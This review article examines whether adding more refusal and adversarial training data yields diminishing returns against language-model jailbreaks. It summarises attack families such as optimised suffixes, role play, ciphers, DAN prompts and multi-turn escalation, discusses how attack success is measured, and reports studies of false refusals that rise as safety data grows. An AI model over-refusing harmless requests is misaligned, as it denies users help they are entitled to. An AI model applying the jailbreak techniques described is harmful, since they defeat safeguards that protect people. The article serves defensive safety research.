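# Diminishing returns from scaling adversarial training and safety data for language models

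## How models are trained against jailbreaks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They learn from enormous collections of existing writing, and some of what they learn could help someone commit fraud or build a weapon. Developers therefore train the models to refuse certain requests, but users and researchers keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get the models to answer anyway.

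Developers mostly respond to jailbreaks with more training. They collect the jailbreaks that worked, pair them with the behaviour they wanted, and train the model again. Some also train a second model to screen the first model's inputs and outputs. Developers now devote far more labour and computing power to this work than they did in 2022, and researchers can measure whether protection has increased in proportion.

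### How a model learns to refuse

A language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests after its initial training. Developers of current models usually train this tendency in two stages, according to the OpenAI paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026).

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People or another model write demonstrations, each pairing a harmful request with the answer the developer wants. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example answers. The language model generates its own replies to malicious prompts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

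In the older version of this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a preference model scores the language model's replies. People see two replies to the same prompt and mark the worse one. The preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write replies that score highly.

Both stages give the model a tendency generalised from examples, not a rule, and there is no guarantee that this tendency extends far beyond those examples. It can also extend too far, making the model less useful by causing it to refuse harmless requests. These are called false refusals. To limit them, safety data normally includes borderline requests paired with helpful answers, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Making a model safer does not necessarily increase false refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that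 GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Why developers train on the attacks they find

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), formally defines a jailbreak as an attack that applies some transformation T to a harmful prompt P, which the model would refuse, and sends T(P) instead. The attack succeeds if the model's reply fulfils the intent of P. Because the transformation changes the form of the request but not the harm, a model can refuse every plainly worded request in its training data and still comply with the same requests in disguise.

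A model learns little from more plain requests that it already refuses. Training on successful jailbreaks is more useful because they are cases where its learned tendency to refuse failed.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to prompt Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target that behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks and thinks that probably no model can be made fully robust.

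Developers, including OpenAI, also retest old jailbreaks on new models to check that later training has not undone earlier repairs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for cyberattack help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques but does not state how much data or computation they took, so readers cannot work out the return on either.

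### The early human red teams

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do. In an early large effort with language models, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States and gathered 38,961 attacks (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The workers tried to make an assistant behave badly in open-ended conversations. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, which produced the comparisons needed to train a preference model.

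The team compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At each size they tested a plain model, a model prompted with examples of good behaviour, an RLHF model, and rejection sampling, in which the system drafts sixteen replies and shows only those that the preference model rates least harmful. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers suspected that this was because its replies were evasive.

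This is only weak early evidence that safety training helps more in bigger models. The RLHF trend appears in the preference model's harmlessness score, which those models were trained to maximise. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size in the workers' ratings of their own success. They also tested only three sizes, which makes any trend hard to identify, as Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

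The paper's account of the gaps in its data has held up better. About 50 of the workers wrote some 80% of the attacks. Some workers filled in a template over and over because they earned more by finishing tasks quickly. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic staff, attacking the models informally, found that they could get harmful output by asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, but none of the nearly 39,000 attacks in the released data used that method.

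Human effort is also limited in volume. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of work by Wallace and colleagues, argues that exercises with human attackers take too long and cannot supply the number and variety of examples that training needs. Wallace and colleagues add that a model trained on a small set of examples quickly overfits, learning their specific patterns and remaining vulnerable to an attacker who changes approach. They therefore trained an attacking model, using about as much computation as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. They aimed it mainly at prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an AI agent, so their headline numbers do not directly apply to refusals, although their reasoning about data does.

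### Three things a developer can buy more of

The simplest way to expand safety training data is to add more plain refusal examples. One example might pair a request for an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords with a reply that declines and offers to explain how to recognise such emails. These examples are easy to produce in bulk and do not depend on which model is being trained.

Adversarial training uses items that depend on the model being trained. The developer attacks the current version, adds the successful attacks to the training data, trains the model, and then attacks the new version. An item might be the same request for a bank email, now followed by a string of odd tokens that a search program found to make this particular model comply, with the refusal again as the target. Once the model has learned to resist that string, the developer has to start the search over,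 so every round requires computation for attacking as well as training. Other attacks look more ordinary. Wallace and colleagues also build tasks in which an innocent conversation about debugging software drifts towards writing malware. These items have a scoring guide instead of a target reply, which is used to measure how close the model came to a maximally harmful answer.

A guard classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks the ones it scores as harmful. Each of its training items has a label, whereas items of the other two kinds have a reply or a score. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the items from a list of rules, which might permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. One item could be a question about how to get such a chemical, machine-translated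 into French and labelled harmful. A school chemistry question translated the same way would be labelled harmless, so that the classifier does not simply learn to block French.

Developers can replace the classifier quickly because doing so leaves the main model unchanged, as in the Fable 5 repair. They can also adjust the threshold at which it blocks a request. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wider margin catches more attacks without new training data, but it also causes more false refusals. Comparing two classifiers with different thresholds therefore shows little about the effect of their training data.

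### The main attack families

Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven types by mechanism. For questions about training, a coarser division into five families is enough.

- Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, often gibberish to a human reader, that a search algorithm appends to a request and adjusts until the model complies.
- Role play wraps the request in a fiction or assigns the model a character who would answer it.
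- Ciphers and translation put the request into a code or a less common language, where the model can still follow it but its habit of refusing may be weaker.
- Many-example prompts fill a long input with samples of an assistant answering harmful questions, so that one more answer fits the pattern.
- Gradual multi-turn escalation begins with harmless talk and moves towards the real request over several messages.

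Some of these attacks need more access to the model than others. The best-known suffix method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. The attacker must therefore have a copy of the model or of a similar one. Role play and gradual escalation need only a chat window. Xu and colleagues found that most published attacks work through this kind of ordinary access, which also makes them easy to repeat.

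Attack families also differ in how well they work. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers five attack families and seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Attacks that obscure the wording of a request had the highest pooled success rate and succeeded at least some of the time on every model. An average over all families can hide a model's weakness to one of them.

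### What attack success rate measures

Attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Both halves of the fraction need care.

A model's attack success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per request. If an attack works on 2% of attempts and an attacker tries it 100 times on each request, the success rate per request is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, assuming the tries are independent. Both conventions are in use, sometimes for the same system. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as lost if any attack on it succeeds, while OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red averages over all attempts. The rate also depends on which test items are counted. Howe and colleagues count only items that the model handled correctly before the attack, because otherwise a mistake might reflect incompetence rather than the attack.

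A test can involve thousands of replies, so researchers usually use an automated judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. The crudest judges search for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success. Others are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, or general language models instructed to grade the reply, with instructions ranging from a single line to a detailed scoring guide. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the judge compares the reply with the original harmful request and is not given the disguised version, because the disguise could mislead the judge too.

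*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automated judges on identical replies. For 520 GCG attacks on the model Llama-3, one classifier put the success rate at 1.9%, another at 7.7%, and a human annotator at 5.0%. The first classifier's rate was low largely because it missed cases of fake news and fake reviews. The second's was high largely because it flagged refusals as harmful, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or weapons. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. Across both models in the study, one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5 gave a rate of 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

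Human judges are also an imperfect standard. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate a sample of the attacks again on a five-point scale, and their agreement score was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

Attack success rates are still useful for detecting large differences. When Wan and colleagues compared GCG with a far stronger method, which edits the model's internals to suppress refusal, all eight judges ranked the second method higher by a wide margin. A fall in attack success from 90% to 20% would probably still appear with a different judge, but a fall from 5% to 2% may not. Well-defended models now score in that lower range on many tests, and arguments about diminishing returns tend to concern differences of this size. The safest comparisons use the same judge, attacks and number of attempts, and vary only the training.

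Suppose a developer trains a model this way, then doubles the training data and sees attack success drop. Would the next doubling reduce it as much? Would the model also better resist an attack that nobody had thought of when the developer assembled the data?

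## What it means for returns to diminish

Whether the returns from more safety data diminish depends on whether they are measured as absolute or proportional reductions in the attack success rate. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against a model trained on 1,000 safety examples, 10% with 2,000 examples, 2.5% with 4,000, and about 0.6% with 8,000. The first doubling removed 30 percentage points and the last removed fewer than two, so the absolute returns diminished sharply. But each doubling cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value, so the proportional returns stayed roughly constant.

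Someone who says that safety training has diminishing returns could mean any of four things:

- Each added example removes fewer percentage points of attack success than the one before.
- Each doubling of the data cuts attack success by a smaller proportion than the doubling before.
- Attack success approaches a floor above zero, and more training of the same kind does not get below it.
- Each unit the developer spends on defence forces the attacker to add less effort than the previous unit did.

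Only the claim about percentage points is true of the invented series. That claim is almost bound to be true, because a rate that starts at 40% can fall by at most 40 points. The other three claims are more useful to test because they could turn out to be false.

### Power laws, floors and log-odds

The invented series follows a power law:

ASR = a·D^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, D is the amount of training data, a sets the overall level, and b sets how quickly attack success falls. Doubling D multiplies ASR by 2^(−b), however large D already is. In the series that factor is a quarter, so b is 2. If b were 0.5, the developer would need sixteen times the data to get the same fall. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Proportional returns are diminishing if the measured points flatten out above that line.

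Flattening does not prove that there is a floor. A rate that went 40%, 20%, 13%, 10% over successive doublings would fall by a smaller proportion each time, but it could still get as close to zero as the developer liked, given enough data. A floor needs a term of its own:

ASR = c + a·D^(−b)

If c is 2%, the rate never drops below 2%, however much the developer spends. Researchers can test for a floor by fitting this formula and checking whether c is clearly above zero. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does this for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Across six tasks, with host models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and up to a million labels, no fitted floor exceeded 0.002. Some estimates were imprecise, and for prompt injection, one version of the fit allowed a floor as high as 0.033. These figures measure probe error, not attack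 success, so they do not show whether jailbreaks have a floor.

Power laws also break down at high rates. Run backwards by one halving, the invented series would give an attack success rate of 160% at 500 examples. Researchers avoid this by working with the odds, ASR/(1 − ASR), which can take any positive value, and fitting a straight line to their logarithm:

log(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = m − b·log D

Howe and colleagues use this form with the attacker's computation in place of D. They show that it becomes a power law when ASR is low, because 1 − ASR is then almost 1. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fitted log-odds lines to more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with the capability gap between the two on the horizontal axis. In percentages, such a line becomes an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at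 both ends.

Percentage points can be misleading because the curve that converts log-odds to success rates is flat at both ends. Training that divides an attack's odds of success by four lowers a success rate of 90% to 69%, one of 50% to 20%, and one of 5% to 1.3%. The improvement in log-odds is the same each time, but in percentage points the training looks most productive in the middle and almost useless at the bottom.

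### Why small rates still matter

The earlier calculation, in which a 2% rate per attempt became about 87% over 100 attempts, is one case of a general formula. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is about 10%. A difference of less than one percentage point in the success rate per attempt therefore determines whether a persistent attacker will probably succeed.

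The invented series looks quite different against an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each request. That attacker gets practically every request answered after 1,000 or 2,000 training examples, 92% after 4,000, and about 45% after 8,000. The first doubling lowered the success rate per attempt by 30 percentage points but barely reduced this attacker's success, while the last doubling cut it roughly in half.

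Comparisons of attacks that ignore the number of attempts can be badly misleading. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine an earlier study in which one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first attack had 392 tries at each request, while GCG had one. A method that worked on only 1% of tries would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

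The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some requests are more likely to get through than others. An average rate of 1% could mean that each request has a 1% chance on every attempt, or that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. In the second case, 100 attempts at each request still succeed on only 1% of requests, not the 63% given by the formula.

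Real data fall between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed repeated attacks on models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, using 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the prompts, that chance mostly shrank much more slowly, as a power law in the number of attempts, because a few prompts had extremely low success rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law, but its model also attributes the shape of the curve to differences between prompts. Putting an average success rate into the formula therefore tends to overstate the chance that plain repetition will succeed.

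Attempts also aren't independent when the attacker learns from each refusal. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so the formula can understate the danger. But if the system's replies aren't random, sending the same prompt again gives the attacker no new chance of success.

Most chatbots' answers vary somewhat at random, so repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a weak model to comply. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, worded plainly and without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. None succeeded on a single try. When each request was tried 100 times, an AI grader counted at least one success for 50% of them, while the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%.

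### The cost to the attacker

A simple measure of attacker effort is the average number of attempts needed for one success, which is 1/p if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. In the invented series, this number rises from 2.5 to 10, 40 and 160, quadrupling each time the developer doubles the data. By this measure the developer's returns are growing, even though each doubling takes fewer percentage points off the attack success rate.

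This happens because b is greater than 1. Under a power law, the number of attempts an attacker needs grows in proportion to D^b, so if b were below 1, doubling the data would less than double that number. A floor on the attack success rate would be worse for the developer. If the rate never fell below 2%, the attacker would never need more than 50 attempts on average.

Many attackers search for a better prompt instead of repeating the same one, and their main cost is computation. Researchers can fix a success rate and measure how much computation, A, the attacker needs to reach it after the defender has spent an amount C on training:

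A ∝ C^s

If s is 1, doubling the defender's spending forces the attacker to spend twice as much. If s is 0.5, the defender must spend four times as much to have the same effect. Howe and colleagues fixed the success rate at 2% and found values of s below 1 for every model size they plotted.

Estimating s requires an experiment that varies both attacker effort and the amount of training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites several studies in which attack success rises predictably with the number of attempts, and points out that these laws describe attacker effort, not model size. They do not describe the effect of training data either, because a curve for one fixed model cannot show how far it would move if the developer doubled the training.

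### What can look like a floor

Measured attack success can stop falling even while the model continues to improve. One cause is judge error. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected relation between the measured and the true rate:

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. As the true attack success rate approaches zero, the measured rate levels off at the FPR.

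The table below extends the invented series. The last column assumes a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes.

| Training examples | True rate, no floor | True rate, 2% floor | No floor, as measured by the imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 37.2% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 8,000 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

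By the last row, a model with a real floor and a model without one look almost identical. More training would not help distinguish them, since both figures would settle at 2%. Having people read the flagged replies would show which model has the real floor.

Real judges can make far more mistakes than this. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) checked their judge, Meta's guard classifier Llama Guard 3, against human labels. Five of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies from ten models, with three reading each reply. When "uncertain" labels were excluded, Llama Guard 3 agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time on average, while the raters agreed with each other 75.48% of the time.

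The researchers conclude that the judge is reliable, but the two percentages are probably not comparable. The human figure appears to count only replies where all three raters agreed, which is a stricter test than agreeing with one rater at a time. Counting the uncertain labels, all three raters chose the same label for 726 replies, and exactly two did for another 247. On average, two raters therefore agreed about 81% of the time, so people probably agreed with each other slightly more than the judge agreed with them.

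Judge errors distort the measured attack success rate most when few attacks succeed. At higher rates, missed successes and false alarms partly cancel out, but at very low rates there are hardly any successes to miss, so most of the errors are false alarms.

Repeated attempts make false alarms worse. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would count an attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if every reply were harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in practice, using 6,642 replies labelled by people. In one comparison, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt ranked highest before the researchers corrected for false alarms and lowest afterwards. The study also found that four judges, including Llama Guard 3, did little better than chance. However,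 another judge had already flagged all the labelled replies as harmful, so the sample probably contained unusually many difficult cases.

Faulty test questions can also put a floor under the measured attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier benchmark and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that behaved perfectly would answer the two permissible prompts, and the benchmark would record a 20% attack success rate in that category.

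Researchers studying image classifiers met the same difficulty. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws that implied a limit to robustness on small photographs altered by an attacker. When they showed people the images their best model got wrong, people misclassified many of them too. The alterations had spoiled some images, so part of the apparent limit came from the test.

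An easy benchmark produces a plateau simply because there is little left to measure. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested on four benchmarks, and on one of them every model scored below 10% before they trained it. They describe two of the four as close to saturation and found the patterns there noisier. Scores on such a benchmark can stay flat even if models improve greatly against harder attacks.

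Small test sets have a similar effect. With 50 requests and one try at each, the lowest nonzero rate a researcher can record is 2%, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Small samples can also distort the shape of a curve. *Escaping Alignment* argues that a reported change in how attack success grows with the number of attempts may come from small datasets rather than a real change in the underlying law.

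Finally, the training data may be repetitive. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that there are only so many fundamentally distinct dangerous requests, and that the refusals used as target answers are much alike. If a developer doubles a dataset by rewording existing examples, a plateau shows that rewording has stopped helping, but new kinds of examples might still help.

### What the developer is doubling

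The formulas don't specify what D should count. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built the Egida dataset of 61,830 prompts by applying 20 attack styles to 2,949 requests. Its size could be 61,830, 2,949 or 20, depending on whether D counts examples, distinct requests or attack styles. A study that adds examples within the same 20 styles and a study that adds new styles could both report doubling their data, but their curves would measure different effects.

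A round of adversarial training is also a variable unit. Howe and colleagues strengthened their attack search during training, from 8 search steps to 64, because a fixed-strength attack hardly ever worked on later versions of a model. Later rounds therefore used more computation and supplied harder examples. Howe and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more computation, so whether size makes adversarial training more efficient depends on which of the two is measured.

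Two studies are comparable only if they scale the same quantity, whether examples, distinct attack types, rounds or computation. The starting point also matters. Researchers outside the big developers usually begin with a released model that has already had safety training, and according to Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, the preference datasets behind leading open models often contain millions of examples. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 added examples doubles the data the researchers contribute, but it may barely change the total safety data the model has seen.

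## Adding more refusal examples

The most direct way to measure the return on safety data is to train copies of a model that differ only in the number of refusal examples in their training data, then send them the same harmful requests. Tests of this kind go back to 2023. In most of them, the first few hundred or few thousand examples produced much of the improvement in safety. The effect of further examples depended on their kind, and adding more often increased false refusals.

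### The first size tests

Meta ran an early test in 2023 while developing Llama 2. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of roughly 100,000 safety examples. One reward model then scored the answers for safety, and another scored them for helpfulness. With more safety data, the average safety score rose substantially and answers with very low safety scores gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed level.

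A reward model's average score can't be converted into an attack success rate, so the test doesn't show how many jailbreaks each batch of data stopped. The developers also counted false refusals on ordinary prompts and on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Both rates rose with more safety data. With all the data, the rate was still only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but much higher on borderline ones.

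Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used far less data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers, and GPT-3.5 generated the safe answers.

Without safety data, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Automated harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Scores on standard tests of general ability did not drop. With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions like "Where can I shoot a photo?"

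Bianchi and colleagues used only direct requests in their harmful test prompts, and they expected expert attackers to find jailbreaks that worked on their models. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide…") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. So a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse direct requests, but mainly when they are phrased like its training examples.

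### Plain and disguised examples

WildJailbreak, a 2024 dataset, made it possible to separate the effect of the amount of safety data from the effect of its type. It contains 262,000 prompts with answers. The prompts are either harmful or harmless, and each kind comes in plain and disguised forms. Language models wrote the disguised prompts by rewriting plain requests with several jailbreak tactics at once, using tactics collected from real users' conversations with chatbots. The disguised harmless prompts look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous.

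The creators then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples and up to 50,000 of each kind of safety example. The table shows results for five of the mixes. The "separate jailbreaks" are human-written templates from another source.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Separate jailbreaks answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
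|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain examples almost eliminated compliance with plain requests but did little against disguised ones. The amount of data can't explain this, because the disguised-only mix also contained two of the four kinds of examples and cut compliance with disguised requests to 2.5%. That figure is low partly because the same process produced the disguised prompts for training and testing, so the model was tested on new prompts of a type it had already seen. The separate jailbreaks still worked 14% of the time against the best mix.

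The harmless examples reduced successful jailbreaks as well as false refusals. A model trained only on harmful examples, plain and disguised, answered 36.7% of the separate jailbreaks, compared with 14.0% for the model also trained on harmless ones. One possible reason is that when every disguised prompt in training is harmful, the model can learn to refuse by recognising those particular disguises. If half the disguised prompts are harmless, it has to attend to the request underneath.

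In a separate test, the creators mixed different amounts of this safety data into 150,000 general examples. They scored each model by averaging how often it resisted harmful requests and how often it answered harmless ones. Adding 2,000 safety examples improved the score considerably, but getting it above 95% took up to 60,000. Bianchi and colleagues had needed at most 1,000 for a substantial improvement on direct requests. The two thresholds aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that data requirements grow quickly once a model has to handle disguised requests as well.

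### The Egida study

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues turned 2,949 harmful questions into 61,830 attack prompts to create the Egida dataset. They used it to test how the amount of training data affects a model's resistance to attacks that were missing from training. The four models they used already had safety training: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

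The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, unlike RLHF, needs no separate preference model. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To build the items, the researchers ran each model on the training prompts and kept only the prompts that produced an unsafe answer. They used that answer as the rejected one and a safe reply from an unrelated model as the preferred one.

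This filter left between 2,153 and 6,410 usable items out of 61,830, depending on the model. Models that resist more attacks have less of this data because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

The researchers divided both topics and attack styles between training and testing. Training covered subjects such as violent crime, cybercrime and hate, while the tests covered weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health. They chose some of the test styles because they had drawn the most unsafe answers from the original models. One was DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play prompt stating that the model has no rules. The training and test styles were not fully separate, because ReNeLLM, an attack method that rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, supplied two of the training styles and one of the test styles. Part of the test therefore used a new variant of an attack method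 already seen in training.

Training on all available items lowered attack success on the unseen styles and topics by 10% to 30%, which appears to mean percentage points. Most of the gain came within the first 2,000 items, except for Qwen-2.5-7B, which improved roughly linearly with the amount of data. At the cloud prices the study assumes, the largest training runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

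Steady proportional returns would produce much the same pattern as the 2,000-item result, so that result isn't good evidence that more data of this kind is nearly worthless. In the earlier invented series, every doubling had the same proportional effect, yet about three-quarters of the fall between 1,000 and 8,000 examples happened by 2,000.

The data also stop soon after the supposed plateau begins. Even for the model with 6,410 items, the data end less than two doublings past 2,000. For the model with 2,153 items, "most of the gain" had to come within the first 2,000, because only 153 items remained.

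Judge error makes the end of the curve even harder to interpret. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that the most successful attack style worked only around 5% of the time after training. Their judge, Llama Guard 3, disagreed with human raters often enough that some of those successes may well be false alarms.

The straight-line fall in attack success for Qwen-2.5-7B contradicts even the weakest claim about diminishing returns. Each added example removes as many percentage points as the one before, so each doubling cuts the rate by a larger proportion than the last. This can't continue forever, because the rate would reach zero. The model may still have been on the steep middle part of the S-shaped curve, and attack success might have levelled off with more data.

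Model family affected safety more than size did. After 1,000 training items, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues could not find a cause in the published descriptions of how the two families were trained. A developer therefore can't assume that the 2,000-item figure from one model holds for another.

The Egida experiments also tested whether variety mattered more than volume, by training on one, two, four or six topics and on one, two, four, eight or twelve attack styles. More variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly, while adding more examples had a clearer effect. In WildJailbreak, by contrast, the type of example made an enormous difference. The results may differ partly because WildJailbreak compared plain requests with disguised ones, while Egida mostly compared few disguises with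 many, since all but one of its twelve styles appear to be disguises of some kind. The Egida models had also already been through extensive safety training and may have seen many of these styles before.

### A size test on mixture-of-experts models

Later work found similar results with even less data. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that divide much of their network into parts called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The method finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often and trains only those to refuse. It then trains the router, the component that chooses the experts, to route a jailbreak as it would route the plain version of the same request.

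In one experiment, researchers trained OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B on one attack at a time. The attacks were FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of a request; DeepInception, which nests the request inside a story; and a third that rewrites the request persuasively. In most settings, training on 25% to 50% of the available attack samples worked about as well as training on all of them. Results for the persuasive attack were less regular.

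With the full data, every model gave harmless replies to 100% of the held-out requests disguised with the attack used in training, so extra samples could not help much against that attack. The average rate of harmless replies over all three attacks, including the two missing from training, is more informative. In the main results with full data, that average was only about 35% to 66%, which left plenty of room for improvement. It still stayed roughly level in most settings as the researchers varied the number of samples, so more samples of one attack apparently did little to protect against the others.

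Liang and colleagues ran this size test only with their own method, so the results may not apply to ordinary training. When they trained all of a model's parameters instead, harmlessness was also very high, but the Qwen model refused 50% to 97% of harmless test prompts, depending on the attack, compared with 5% for the original model.

### The cost in false refusals

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured false refusals on two sets of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, one of about 80,000 prompts and a harder one of about 1,000. When the models were trained on Egida data alone, refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the four. The refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the safest of the four, climbed above 20% on both sets as its training data approached 4,000 items.

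To test larger datasets, the researchers added examples from other sources and trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. At 50,000, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused up to 35% of the prompts in the larger set and 70% of those in the harder one. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed stable even with the largest datasets. The two models differ in both family and size, so this comparison can't show which difference protected Qwen.

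These figures are rough. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they acknowledge that a model can begin that way and still answer the question. The larger runs also mixed in unlabelled data from other sources, so they don't isolate the effect of more Egida examples. Even so, the figures make it doubtful that adding more refusals will keep lowering attack success.

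Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran a cleaner test of the effect of the number of safety examples. They trained four base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 general examples and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. They also varied the target answers, using a bare refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), a reason why the request was harmful, or both.

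The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a proper answer to harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Partial refusals count as failures.

| Safety examples | Bare refusal | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| 512 | 68% | 63% | 29% |
| 1,024 | 75% | 64% | 33% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 66% | 34% |

Each doubling of the number of bare refusals made the model less useful, and there was little safety left to gain on plain harmful requests. On AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, the model complied 3% of the time after training on 256 examples and 1% after 2,048. But on four benchmarks of jailbreaks and other difficult harmful requests, the model trained on 256 bare refusals still complied 25% of the time on average. Kim and Kim did not repeat those tests with more data, so more refusals might have helped there.

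### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

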